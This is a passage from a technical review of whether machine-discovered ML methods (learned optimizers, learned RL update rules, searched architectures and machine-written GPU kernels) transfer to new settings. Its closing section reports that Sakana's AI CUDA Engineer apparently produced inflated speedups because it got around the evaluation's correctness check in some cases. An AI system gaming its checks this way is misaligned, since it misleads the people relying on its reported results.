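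These tasks resembled VeLO's practice tasks, though, and further away the picture changed. Metz and colleagues are unusually frank about where it failed:

- It matched a heavily tuned Adam on smaller vision transformers and fell behind on one with 650 million weights. Few practice tasks had involved models even 5% as large as 500 million weights.
- A language model with 8 billion weights was unstable and did worse than with an untuned Adafactor, although VeLO had a batch four times as large.
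- Practice runs had at most 20,000 steps at first and 200,000 after a final round of meta-training. On a network that predicts the properties of crystals, VeLO was far better than the baseline up to about 150,000 steps, but at 200,000 its results got worse in absolute terms.
- In reinforcement learning, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk less well than with Adam. With a second training method, it only learned to stand still.

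Some language models with 100 million weights also diverged because their internal values kept growing. Adding weight decay fixed this but introduced a setting to tune, and VeLO was meant to make tuning unnecessary.

### The re-test of VeLO

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, independently tested VeLO on four tasks from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks. They compared it with five standard optimizers at their default settings, which are weaker baselines than tuned optimizers. Each optimizer had a limited time to reach one target on the training data and another on held-out validation data. The table shows the minutes each optimizer needed, with a dash where it ran out of time.

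| Task | Adam, training | VeLO, training | Adam, validation | NAdamW, validation | VeLO, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on adverts | 62 | – | 127 | 116 | – |
| Reconstructing MRI scans | 97 | – | – | – | 95 |
| Classifying ImageNet pictures | 806 | – | – | 1,058 | 1,043 |
| Predicting properties of molecules | 155 | 220 | – | – | 146 |

Adam reached all four training targets, while VeLO reached one and took longer. This is a poor result for VeLO, because its meta-training rewarded only low training error.

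The comparison puts VeLO at a disadvantage. The user has to specify the number of training steps in advance, and VeLO's error falls sharply just before the end, so it tends to reach any target late. Rezk and colleagues therefore also tested it with the specified length set 25% shorter. It still reached only one training target, this time on adverts. They conclude that the specified length needs tuning, contrary to the claim that VeLO has no settings to tune.

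VeLO did better than any of its rivals on validation data, reaching three of the four targets. Rezk and colleagues suspect that this was partly an accident, because several of the tasks are prone to overfitting. On those tasks, further progress on the training data makes validation results worse, so making less progress protects an optimizer. Someone who wanted a usable model without any tuning would still have done well to choose VeLO on these tasks. But on ImageNet it reached 72.9%, while a configuration listed as the product of a settings search reached 77.5%, so an ordinary search helped more than VeLO's meta-training.

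The re-test covered only four tasks. It contradicts the idea that VeLO is faster in general, but not the results on the 83 small tasks, which it did not repeat.

### Cheaper learned optimizers

Later work mostly gave up on very large meta-training and tried to make small practice tasks more representative of large ones.

In *μLO*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2026) tried to make learned optimizers work better on wider networks. They used the maximal update parametrization, a set of rules that scale a layer's starting weights and updates according to its width, so that one step changes the layer's outputs by a similar amount in narrow and wide networks. With the same computing budget, optimizers trained this way did substantially better on wider networks than ordinary learned optimizers. They also did better on networks five times deeper and runs 25 times longer than those in meta-training,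 although the rules had not been expected to help with either. According to the team's slides, *Compute-Efficient Meta-Generalization of Learned Optimizers*, μLO outperforms VeLO on the kinds of task used to meta-train μLO but does worse on unfamiliar kinds. The scaling rules seem to solve the problem of size but not to remove the need for varied meta-training tasks.

Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Versatile Optimizers on a Compute Diet*, reduced the cost of meta-training to 24 GPU-hours with an optimizer called Celo. It failed on large tasks, and some of the same researchers later blamed its learning-rate schedule, which was also learned. In the successor, described by Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, people choose the step size and the schedule again. For each matrix of weights, the update is

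Δ = output of the learned network

Δ ← orthogonalised Δ, divided by its typical size

w ← w − η · (Δ + αw)

Only the first line is learned. The second uses the same matrix operation as Muon, the third is ordinary weight decay, and AdamW updates the weights that do not form a matrix.

Celo2 was meta-trained for 4.5 GPU-hours on four image collections shrunk to 8×8 pixels, in runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. On a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than the models used in meta-training, it reached a lower final error than AdamW or VeLO. On a vision transformer trained for 50,000 steps, 25 times its longest meta-training run, it reached VeLO's final error in about half the steps, even though only VeLO's meta-training had included vision transformers and ImageNet. In Atari games it did about as well as AdamW, while VeLO levelled off at much lower scores.

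The baselines in the language tests may have been a little weak. Moudgil and colleagues tried seven learning rates for AdamW, none above 0.001, and the best rate for the smaller models could well be higher.

Their ablations, which changed one component at a time, suggest that restricting what the network controls and adding variety to its training both help Celo2 transfer. They used a simpler version without the matrix operation to train a language model with 30 million weights, and the final error was 3.81. The error was 3.96 when the update was not divided by its typical size, and 3.90 when the network could adjust the size of each update, as in earlier designs. The largest increase, to 4.42, came from no longer rescaling the practice models' weights at random, which had exposed the optimizer to gradients of many sizes.

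A comparison with Muon suggests that the learned part of Celo2 may contribute little to the final result. Moudgil and colleagues matched the size of the two optimizers' updates, so the only remaining difference was that Muon orthogonalises a running average of gradients, while Celo2 orthogonalises its network's output. On a language model with 124 million weights, Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but the final errors were almost the same, at 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon. Celo2 also needs more memory than AdamW because it stores more running averages.

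Huang and colleagues then developed a method, ELO, to address the shortage of training on late steps. In ELO, 80% of the training runs used in meta-training resume from a saved point in an earlier run, where the error was lowest before it levelled off or rose. This change alone made meta-training unstable, because a barely trained optimizer was starting from the hardest points. They therefore had the optimizer first imitate an established one, AdamW or Muon, and gradually let it follow its own updates. Meta-training took less than seven GPU-hours.

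The effect was largest on a simple learned optimizer without Celo2's matrix operation. When it was used to train a vision transformer on ImageNet, the model's accuracy rose from 32.1% to 75.2%, compared with 74.0% for AdamW. With Celo2 itself, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 76.4%. This suggests that the simple optimizer failed largely because of how people had trained it, and that its form limited it less than it had seemed to.

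| Optimizer | Cost of meta-training | Practice tasks | Largest test model (weights) | Result at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | about 4,000 TPU-months | Many kinds of small network | 8 billion | Behind untuned Adafactor |
| Celo2 | 4.5 GPU-hours | Four sets of 8×8 pictures | 1.3 billion | Ahead of AdamW |
| Celo2 with ELO | under 7 GPU-hours | Four sets of 8×8 pictures | 1.3 billion | Ahead of AdamW, behind Muon |

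With ELO, Celo2 beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights but lost to it at 1.3 billion. Size is the obvious explanation, and Huang and colleagues report that their optimizers carry over across model sizes less well than strong hand-designed ones. Selection may also have contributed, because the two wins came on tasks they had used to develop the method. They compared experts for imitation on the 30-million model and chose the share of resumed runs on the 124-million model. They did most of this tuning with the simpler optimizer, which should limit the effect, but the 1.3-billion model is still the cleaner test.

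### Learning rules for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards rather than correct answers, and the rewards may arrive long after the actions that earned them. Its learning rule uses this experience to set targets for which actions to make more likely and what to predict about the future. People wrote the standard rules, such as PPO. A program can search for a better rule by training many agents with a candidate and adjusting it so that later agents earn more reward.

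In 2020, Oh and colleagues at DeepMind developed Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), a learned update rule stored in a neural network. They trained it on families of simple tasks such as grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares to collect objects. LPG could then train agents to play many Atari video games, though it did not seriously rival the best hand-designed rules of the time. *GREMLIN* (2026) cites LPG as an early case of a learned rule that transferred.

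The successor, DiscoRL, which Oh and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, was competitive with hand-designed rules. Its central part is a network that takes a stretch of an agent's experience and produces targets for the agent's outputs. Some of these outputs have a fixed meaning, such as the probability of each action. Others are vectors with no meaning assigned in advance, so the search can discover useful predictions where a human designer would normally specify something like expected reward. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) describes DiscoRL as a rule that can match or surpass hand-designed ones on Atari, ProcGen (a set of games with randomly generated levels) and Crafter (a survival game).

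Whether those scores show transfer depends on the version of the rule. The search for Disco57 used 57 Atari games, so its strong Atari results are weak evidence of how it performs on unseen tasks. The search did not use ProcGen, where Disco57 still did better than established rules, including MuZero, one of DeepMind's best systems. The search for Disco103, the released version, used 103 games, including ProcGen and a set of three-dimensional mazes and puzzles, so Crafter is a better test of transfer than ProcGen for that version.

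Using a wider variety of games for discovery improved results on unseen ones. Disco103 was about as good as Disco57 on Atari and better on Crafter. In a separate experiment, Oh and colleagues ran the search on grid worlds like those used to discover LPG, and the resulting rule was much worse on Atari. Celo2, by contrast, was trained on 8×8 pictures and still worked on language models. The likely reason for the difference is that normalised gradients look fairly similar across tasks, whereas a grid world may lack the difficulties, such as long delays before a reward, that a good rule for Atari has to handle.

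*GREMLIN* tests whether people have to design the games. It replaces them with 16 environments whose dynamics and rewards come from randomly generated neural networks, screened once before the search. It is unclear whether longer meta-training would make the resulting rule competitive. It is also unclear how far DiscoRL's success extends to teams. The games used for discovery do not adapt to the agent, but a teammate that is also learning does, and *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* treats how Disco103 behaves in that case as an open question.

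### Rules written by language models

*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) defines each candidate learning rule as a program built around a loss function, the quantity that the agent's training reduces. The agent's network, the optimizer and the training loop stay the same for every candidate, so any difference in results comes from the rule.

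The best-known rule of this kind is DiscoPOP, which Lu and colleagues found in 2024 by having a language model write loss functions for training other language models on human preferences. In this training, the model sees two answers and learns to favour the one that people preferred. DiscoPOP blends the loss of DPO, the standard hand-designed method, with an exponential loss, in proportions that depend on how strongly the model already favours the preferred answer. The search scored candidate losses on chat, but DiscoPOP was also competitive on summarising posts and writing positive film reviews. However, training with DiscoPOP struggled to converge when β, a constant that controls how far the model may drift from its starting point, was very small or very large. The search had used a single value of β, so failing at other values did not lower a candidate's score.

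This failure is familiar from learned optimizers, though this rule is only a few lines long. A readable formula can still depend on the conditions in which a search found it, but the dependence is easier to find because a mathematician can study the loss at untested values of β.

### Weights or formulas

Chen and colleagues, who found Lion, argued that formulas generalise better than learned optimizers. A comparison of Lion, which is a formula, with VeLO, a learned optimizer, appears to support this. The searches for Lion used about a fortieth of VeLO's chip time, though the ratio is rough because the chips were of different generations. Lion then successfully trained models with several billion weights, which VeLO could not do.

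The comparison between Lion and VeLO is confounded, because Lion's users tune its learning rate and weight decay for every new model, while VeLO's users were supposed to tune nothing. Celo2 is also a neural network, but its users set the learning rate, and it stably trains models more than twice the size at which VeLO began to fail. Much of the apparent weakness of neural-network update rules probably came from letting them choose step sizes on tasks very different from those they were trained on.

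Formulas can also fail badly on new tasks. AlphaEvolve's "turbulent" activation function was readable code, but it did far worse than ReLU on ImageNet. Disco103 is a large, opaque network, yet it works on games it was not trained on.

*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie et al., 2025) provides better evidence. It compares several ways of finding and storing the same parts of a reinforcement learning algorithm: evolving rules as networks, fitting formulas to the finished networks, and having a language model propose rules as code. Translating a network into a formula rarely improved its transfer to new tasks, which suggests that a rule's written form is not what makes it general. Training a new network of the same size to imitate the original helped more often. The language model's code transferred well, and took few trials to find, when the rule had few inputs,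 the search started from a good existing formula, and the researchers could retune the rule's settings on the new task. For rules with many inputs, networks were practically the only option.

The claim holds in a weaker form. Formulas found by search tend to transfer well because they are usually short, start from something people had already tested and leave one or two settings for the user to choose. A network can have most of these advantages if its designers normalise its inputs and outputs and don't let it set the step size. However, less of the method is then machine-discovered, as the near-tie between Celo2 and Muon suggests.

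One advantage of formulas is that people can clean them up, as they did with Lion. With a learned optimizer, they can only study its behaviour and write down what seems to work. Sobotka and colleagues began doing this by looking at weight changes that have no effect on a network's output, such as adding the same constant to certain groups of weights in the last layer. The gradient never points in those directions, but learned optimizers moved the weights along them much more than Adam did, especially during the fast early progress. Penalising these movements severely damaged the optimizers' performance. Lion makes them too, because taking the sign of each number distorts the gradient's direction, so unrelated searches may have produced a formula and a network that use the same trick.

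## Did searched architectures transfer better than hand-designed ones?

Searched architectures have transferred about as well as hand-designed ones, and neither have transferred very well. NASNet, an early success, transferred easily from tiny images to large photographs, but later control experiments showed that much of its success came from the search space and training method, which people had designed. Among language models, the Evolved Transformer lost its advantage when another team rebuilt it, but squared ReLU, a small part of the searched architecture Primer, is still in use. Most hand-designed changes did no better in the same tests.

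### NASNet, from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) searched on CIFAR-10 for a small building block, or cell, because training thousands of candidate networks on ImageNet would have taken too much compute. They designed the rest of the layout by hand. Each network consists of many copies of a normal cell, which preserves the height and width of its input, with a few reduction cells in between, which halve them. The same cells can be used to build a larger network by stacking more of them or making them wider.

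A controller, trained with reinforcement learning as in the search for Swish, builds each cell from five blocks. For every block it makes these choices:

1. It picks two inputs from the outputs of the two preceding cells and of earlier blocks in the same cell.
2. It picks an operation for each input from a list of 13, such as a convolution (which combines each point with its neighbours) or pooling (which keeps the average or largest value in a small area).
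3. It either adds the two results or joins them side by side.

These choices allow about 2 × 10¹⁸ descriptions of a cell, though many describe the same cell. The search trained 20,000 small networks for 20 passes each through the data, then fully trained the best 250 to choose the final one. It used 500 GPUs for four days.

The winning cell worked well on ImageNet at every size the team tried. The table counts the arithmetic needed to process one picture.

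| Network | Multiply-adds (billions) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, hand-designed | 0.57 | 70.6% |
| NASNet, small | 0.56 | 74.0% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, hand-designed | 13.2 | 80.1% |
| NASNet, medium | 4.9 | 80.8% |
| SENet, hand-designed | 42.3 | 82.7% |
| NASNet, large | 23.8 | 82.7% |

The largest version of NASNet only matched SENet's accuracy, but with little more than half the arithmetic. Replacing the image network in a standard object-detection system with NASNet also raised the system's score from 36.8 to 40.7.

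It is harder to say how much of this came from the cell. Zoph and colleagues trained NASNet with a new technique, ScheduledDropPath, which randomly switches off more and more connections as training goes on. They say it improved the results significantly, but the hand-designed networks were trained without it, since their figures came from earlier papers.

Searches that used much less compute soon produced cells that were about as good. *ASAP* (2019) retrained several published cells on five other image collections, using identical code and settings. Its own cell came first on four of them and had taken the least compute to find. *XNAS* (2019) also gives results for five collections. NASNet's cell, which took about 2,000 GPU-days to find, was within 0.1 points of a DARTS cell found in one GPU-day on four collections, and 2.6 points worse on the fifth. Architecture search stayed in use for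 a while, including for EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 in 2019, but those searches started from blocks that people had already refined by hand.

### Random architectures as a control

A search deserves credit for a good architecture only if it clearly beats random choice from the same search space. Early papers barely tested this. DARTS, for example, used a random baseline of only 24 architectures on CIFAR-10.

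Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search a fairer budget. In one version, they started training more than 700 random architectures and repeatedly kept only the best quarter for longer training. In another, they used weight sharing, where one large network contains every candidate. They trained this network by activating a random candidate for each batch, then used the shared weights to score thousands of candidates without training each one separately. The errors below are averages over several training runs of each final architecture.

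| Method | CIFAR-10 error | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier random baseline | 3.29% | 4 |
| Random search, early stopping | 3.03% | 9 |
| Random search, shared weights | 2.85% | 9.7 |
| DARTS, repeated by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 10 |
| NASNet, different search space | 2.65% | 2,000 |

A proper random search closed most of the gap to DARTS. Its 2.85% error was a little lucky, since six repetitions of the whole search averaged 2.92%. On a small language-modelling benchmark, random search with shared weights reached a perplexity of 55.5 in one run and 56.5 in another, compared with 55.9 for DARTS. A hand-designed network had already done better, with a perplexity of 54.4.

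Li and Talwalkar also found that short training can mislead a search. They trained four architectures from DARTS for 100 passes through the data, then for 600. The one that ranked first after 100 passes ranked last after 600.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, went further and dropped the search altogether. For each of eight methods, they compared eight searched architectures with eight drawn at random from the same space, trained in the same way. They did this on five image datasets and calculated

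relative improvement = 100 × (searched accuracy − random accuracy) / random accuracy

The results ranged from −3.4% to +2.9%, and the searched architectures were worse than the random ones in 13 of the 40 combinations. Only PDARTS beat the random architectures on all five datasets. On CIFAR-10, which the designers had used to tune their methods' settings, the largest gain was 0.69 percentage points.

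Training tricks mattered much more than the choice of architecture. Yang and colleagues trained random architectures from the DARTS search space for longer, with wider layers, AutoAugment and a few other refinements, which together raised accuracy by over 3 points. The best of eight random architectures then reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the record at the time. With DARTS's ordinary training method, 214 random architectures all scored between 96.2% and 97.6%. Replacing the list of operations with a deliberately poor one lowered the results by only 0.18 points.

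These methods usually search with 8 cells and build the final network with 20, which could change how architectures rank. In the same study, the two depths agreed on the order of about 77% of pairs of architectures. Training the same architectures from two different random starts gave only 74% agreement, so most of the reordering between depths may be noise.

These controls don't prove that searching is useless, because the eight methods all took less than four GPU-days and most relied on shared weights, which give poor estimates of a candidate's quality. When Zoph and colleagues compared their much more compute-intensive search with random search, their search's best network was more than a percentage point better, though they measured this after only 20 passes through CIFAR-10. The search space transferred most reliably. Almost any cell in the DARTS space made a good network, because people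 had chosen the operations and the way cells connect.

### The Evolved Transformer

In 2019 David So, Quoc Le and Chen Liang used an evolutionary algorithm to search for a better transformer for translation. They began with copies of the original transformer and used a search space based on NASNet's. According to *Multi-Pass Transformer for Machine Translation* (2020), the main finding was that a convolution running in parallel with attention did better than attention alone.

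The Evolved Transformer's improvement was small for what its search cost. It scored 29.8 BLEU on English–German translation, while *Scalable Transformers for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports 29.2 for its reproduction of a standard transformer. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of the evolutionary search at up to $150,000. Its own search cost about $1,250 and found a design that was slightly better in three of four comparisons.

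### Primer and squared ReLU

Two years later, *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) searched for a language model architecture that would need less compute to train. This time the search space contained only basic operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication, so a program had to build attention out of them. Most random programs failed within minutes, so the search again started from the transformer.

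The proxy task was to predict text in 64-token passages using a model with about 35 million weights. The search trained each candidate for a fixed amount of computing time and scored it by the perplexity it reached, so a change that slowed each training step could still win if the model learned enough more per step. The search tried about 25,000 programs, stopped training weak ones early and retrained the best 100.

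The winner differed from the transformer in many ways, and So and colleagues tested the changes separately.

| Change in the winning program | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Squared ReLU in the feed-forward layers | Helped consistently |
| Short convolutions in the attention layers | Helped consistently |
| Much wider feed-forward layers | Large gain at 35 million weights, less in larger models |
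| Normalisation after the feed-forward layer | Helped in some cases |
| Altered normalisation formula | Helped in some cases |
| Shared weights for queries and keys | Generally harmful |
| Learned scaling of attention outputs | Unusable with texts of varying length |
| Multiplications by constants such as −1.12 | None |

Only two of these eight changes were generally useful, and the very wide layers clearly suited small models. The search result would have transferred worse if the whole program could only have been adopted as a unit.

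The short convolutions need some explanation. In attention, every token produces a query, a key and a value, and compares its query with the keys of earlier tokens to decide how much of their values to take in. Primer mixes each query, key and value with those of the two tokens just before it. Squared ReLU is simply

f(x) = max(x, 0)²

The squared ReLU found by the search is closely related to the gated layers that people had designed earlier. If a gated layer uses ReLU and its two input matrices are the same, it multiplies max(x, 0) by x, which gives max(x, 0)². Squared ReLU is therefore a gate that doesn't need a second input matrix.

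So and colleagues report that Primer needed less than half the transformer's computation on the search task. At 500 million weights, it matched the original T5 model with 4.2 times less computation, and at 1.9 billion it matched a model similar to a small GPT-3 with three times less. They claim that the savings grow with the amount of computation, but the two large comparisons can't confirm this because they used different baselines and training set-ups. T5's original layers were also ungated, so SwiGLU would have given part of the 4.2-fold saving. The results are still broad evidence of transfer because they cover three codebases, three text collections and several types of chip, although Primer's discoverers produced all of the evidence.

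Others have adopted squared ReLU. NVIDIA used it in its 2024 Nemotron-4 language models, the largest of which has 340 billion weights. It also became part of the record-setting code in the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest that produced Muon, in which people try to train a small language model to a fixed error as fast as possible. Contestants have good reason to remove anything that slows training, so their keeping squared ReLU is good evidence that it helps models of that size. Nemotron-4 is weaker evidence of an advantage, because nobody outside NVIDIA can see how the same model would have done with SwiGLU.

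### Dozens of modifications in one codebase

The broadest comparison is *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Fedus and colleagues, 2021). The team rebuilt dozens of published changes in a single codebase at Google, starting from a transformer with 223 million weights and keeping either the number of weights or the amount of arithmetic roughly constant where they could. They first trained each variant to fill in missing passages of web text, then trained it further on language understanding (SuperGLUE), summarising news articles and answering factual questions. Separately, they trained every variant from scratch on English–German translation.

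The table shows a selection. The pretraining error is log-perplexity, where lower is better, and higher is better in the other columns.

| Variant | Pretraining error | SuperGLUE | Summaries | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer, ReLU | 1.838 | 71.7 | 17.8 | 26.62 |
| Swish (searched) | 1.847 | 73.8 | 17.7 | 26.75 |
| Evolved Transformer (searched) | 1.863 | 73.7 | 10.8 | 26.58 |
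| SwiGLU | 1.789 | 76.0 | 18.2 | 27.02 |
| GEGLU | 1.792 | 76.0 | 18.3 | 26.87 |
| RMS normalisation | 1.821 | 75.5 | 17.9 | 27.14 |
| Switch Transformer | 1.758 | 75.4 | 18.0 | 26.81 |
| Dynamic convolution | 2.047 | 58.3 | 12.7 | 17.03 |
| Universal Transformer | 2.053 | 70.1 | 14.1 | 23.91 |

The Evolved Transformer did no better than the standard Transformer at translation, the task its designers had used in their search. It was much worse at summarising and trained about 12% more slowly per step. Swish performed almost the same as ReLU except on SuperGLUE.

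Most of the hand-designed changes failed too. Of 51 variants, only 15 ended with a lower pretraining error than the baseline, and five of those were gated layers. Among the 17 variants that changed the overall architecture, the Evolved Transformer came eighth. Narang and colleagues found that most of the changes that helped were small, added weights or computation, or had been developed in the same codebase. The Switch Transformer, for example, has five times as many weights as the baseline but uses only some of them for each token.

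Mistakes in rebuilding the methods seem unlikely to explain most of the failures. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct. Tuning is a more serious concern, since every variant used the baseline's settings. The team tested this by trying 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer. Its error after a short run fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the standard transformer's 2.182. This one test doesn't rule out that tuning would have made some of the other variants work. The team concluded that changes to the transformer often don't carry over to other codebases and tasks.

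Later practice mostly matches these rankings. Gated layers and RMS normalisation (rescaling a layer's values by their typical size) are now standard in open language models. Mixtures of experts, which include the Switch Transformer, are common in the largest ones. The Evolved Transformer and the Universal Transformer did not become standard.

### The same question at 1 to 3 billion weights

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes. Their baseline, modelled on Llama 2, already had SwiGLU. They trained each version with 1.2 billion weights on 23 billion tokens and averaged its accuracy across 12 tests. They ran the baseline three times to measure noise and found that gains below about half a percentage point mean little.

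Six changes raised the score by more than the noise, six lowered it by more than the noise, and seven made no detectable difference. Only two gains remained after a correction for testing so many changes at once. One was from HybridNorm, but training with it broke down in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. The other was from Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero.

Squared ReLU appears to be the only change on the list that came from an automated search. It ranked fifth of 19, with a gain of 0.5 points over SwiGLU that was not statistically significant after the correction. At 3 billion weights its lead was 0.9 points. All seven promising changes that Zhao and colleagues trained successfully at that size beat the baseline, but they trained that baseline only once, and an unlucky run would have made all seven look better. It is safer to conclude that squared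 ReLU is at least as good as SwiGLU in these models, which is still better than most of the hand-designed changes did.

Keeping the settings fixed again put some methods at a disadvantage. The large loss from one of them, HyperConnections, may also be partly because the version used left out some of the original design.

The tests also showed that searches using prediction error as fitness risk missing large drops in accuracy. A model with sigmoid attention, which drops the usual requirement that attention weights sum to one, had only 2.4% higher prediction error than the baseline, but its average test accuracy was 16 points lower.

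### Architectures found by language-model agents

Recent searches have concentrated on linear attention. Ordinary attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead uses a fixed-size memory that the model updates at each token. DeltaNet, a common baseline, predicts the new token's value from this memory, then uses the error to correct the memory.

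*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system of language-model agents that propose architectures, write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results. In 1,773 experiments, it found 105 designs that the paper calls state-of-the-art. The early rounds used models with about 20 million weights, and the final comparisons used models with about 340 million. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) cites an earlier version of the paper, titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*.

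The evidence doesn't yet show whether searched architectures transfer better than hand-designed ones. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) gives the same two counts and probably describes the same search, so it doesn't count as an independent repetition. It explains that the 105 designs are those that beat DeltaNet in a verification phase, and that people chose five of them for larger tests. The number that passed is hard to interpret without knowing how much DeltaNet's own score varies between runs. Xu and colleagues also report that their best design improved on DeltaNet by nearly three times as much as Mamba2, a hand-designed rival, did. A ratio like this can be large even when both gains are small.

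*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) reports a smaller search with a better test of transfer. Agents evaluated only 63 candidates. The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second memory, a single vector that gives every query the same background information. The model updates this vector first, then fits the main memory to the remaining error. The researchers retrained the winner and three recent rivals, GDN, KDA and GDN2, with about 1.3 billion weights each, and report that the winner remained effective. They had already picked it at a smaller size, so the larger comparison is largely free of the winner's curse. Others have yet to repeat the comparison, and 1.3 billion weights is still small for a language model.

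### Selection by machines and by people

Proposed improvements generally seem to transfer poorly, whether people or machines propose them. The two broad comparisons include only three searched designs outside the gated layers, which is too few to detect a modest difference in either direction. But the Evolved Transformer was in the middle of its group, Swish was close to its baseline, and squared ReLU did better than most. If machine-discovered designs transferred especially poorly, at least one of these three would probably have done unusually badly.

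This is probably because hand-designed methods go through a similar selection process. As with optimizers, people test their ideas on small models and mostly publish the ones that worked. Nobody counts the failures, so readers can't correct for them, whereas a search at least records how many candidates it tried. Narang and colleagues saw an advantage for changes developed in their own codebase, which suggests that people also fit their ideas to their test conditions.

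The winning designs from searches also contain unneeded parts at first, as Lion and Primer both did. People usually propose one change at a time and can explain why it might help.

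## Do machine-written kernels stay fast and correct in other settings?

Machine-written kernels often keep some of their speed advantage on other chips and input sizes, but how much they keep varies a lot, and some become slower than the standard code. Hand-written kernels have the same weakness. Errors are a more serious problem, because early tests were so loose that several of the largest reported speedups were not real. Lost speed matters less for kernels than for optimizers or architectures, because a new kernel search can take a few hours and cost a few dollars.

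### Why speed depends on the setting

A kernel moves numbers between the chip's memory and its processors and does arithmetic on them. Even if the two overlap perfectly, its running time can't be shorter than the larger of

bytes moved / memory bandwidth

operations / arithmetic speed

An activation function does very little arithmetic on each number, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. Multiplying large matrices uses each number many times, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Chips differ in the ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic speed, and a kernel tuned around one limit may run into the other on a different chip. The number format also affects speed, because 16-bit numbers need half the memory traffic of 32-bit numbers, and most AI chips have special circuits that handle some formats much faster than others.

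The shape of the input can matter as much as the chip. A kernel divides a large matrix multiplication into tiles. NVIDIA's A100 has 108 processors. If each handles one tile at a time, a multiplication with 108 tiles takes one round, but one with 109 takes two, so it needs about twice as long for 1% more work. On an H100 with 132 processors, both would fit into a single round.

New chip generations also add features that old kernels don't use. *KernelEvolve* (2025), Meta's account of its own kernel-writing system, gives the example of NVIDIA's move from Ampere to Hopper. Hopper can copy whole blocks of data in the background and has matrix instructions for groups of 128 threads, but kernels need a different structure to benefit from either. According to *AVO* (2026), which describes an evolutionary search for attention kernels, the best kernels for the next generation, Blackwell, give different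 groups of threads different jobs, and some groups only multiply matrices. Experts are also slow to make such changes. *Kevin* (2025) says that an efficient version of FlashAttention, the standard attention kernel, arrived about two years after Hopper's release.

Finally, the compiler sets many details that programmers don't specify, such as the order of instructions. A new compiler version may set them differently, changing a kernel's speed even though its source code is the same. None of this changes what a well-written kernel computes, so a kernel that is fast in only one setting can still be correct in all of them.

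### AlphaEvolve's kernels for Gemini

AlphaEvolve's best-known kernel result is a rule for choosing tile sizes in a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Google's Gemini models. Novikov and colleagues report that the kernel ran 23% faster on average with this rule than with one written by experts, and that the rule cut Gemini's training time by 1%. They tested it on half of the users' input shapes, which they had kept out of the search. This is a fair test of new shapes, but both halves came from the same users and the same kind of chip. The rule changes only how the kernel divides the work, so it could not make the results wrong.

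The two figures show how much of the training time this kernel took. If a kernel takes a share f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then

new time / old time = 1 − f + f/s

With s = 1.23, the kernel needs 18.7% less time, so a 1% overall saving implies f = 0.01/0.187, or about 5%. Because the 1% is rounded, the true share could be anywhere from 3 to 8%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5% of the training time. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, and *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) examines it for machine-written kernels in general. Saving 1% of a training run as large as Gemini's is still worth a lot of money.

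In the second result, AlphaEvolve edited the intermediate code that Google's compiler produces for FlashAttention on GPUs, which engineers rarely touch. Novikov and colleagues report a speedup of up to 32.5% for the kernel (about a quarter less time) and 15% for the steps before and after it. The search checked each candidate on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

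This second improvement applies much more narrowly than the tile rule. The team optimised one configuration of one model and reports no trials on others. A compiler update could also produce different intermediate code, and somebody would then have to make the change again. The team suggests building such improvements into the compiler, which would make them more widely useful. The team says the tile rule is in production but makes no such claim for the attention kernel.

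All these figures come from the developer, and outsiders can't check them without Gemini's code. In an update a year later, Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as a regular tool in designing new TPUs but give no new figure for the Gemini kernel. Google Cloud, which sells access to the system, still quotes the original 23% and 1%. It isn't known whether the tile rule kept its lead on later chips.

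### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an LLM-driven evolutionary search for kernels. It translated operations from PyTorch, the most widely used neural network library, into CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming its GPUs. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over plain PyTorch (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

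Other people tried the kernels and could not confirm these figures. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown and that Lucas Beyer, an OpenAI researcher, pointed to a subtle bug in the code. According to Import AI (2025), an outside user noticed that some kernels scored well because of a flaw in the evaluation program. Within days, Sakana confirmed that this flaw had let the system bypass the correctness check in a number of cases.

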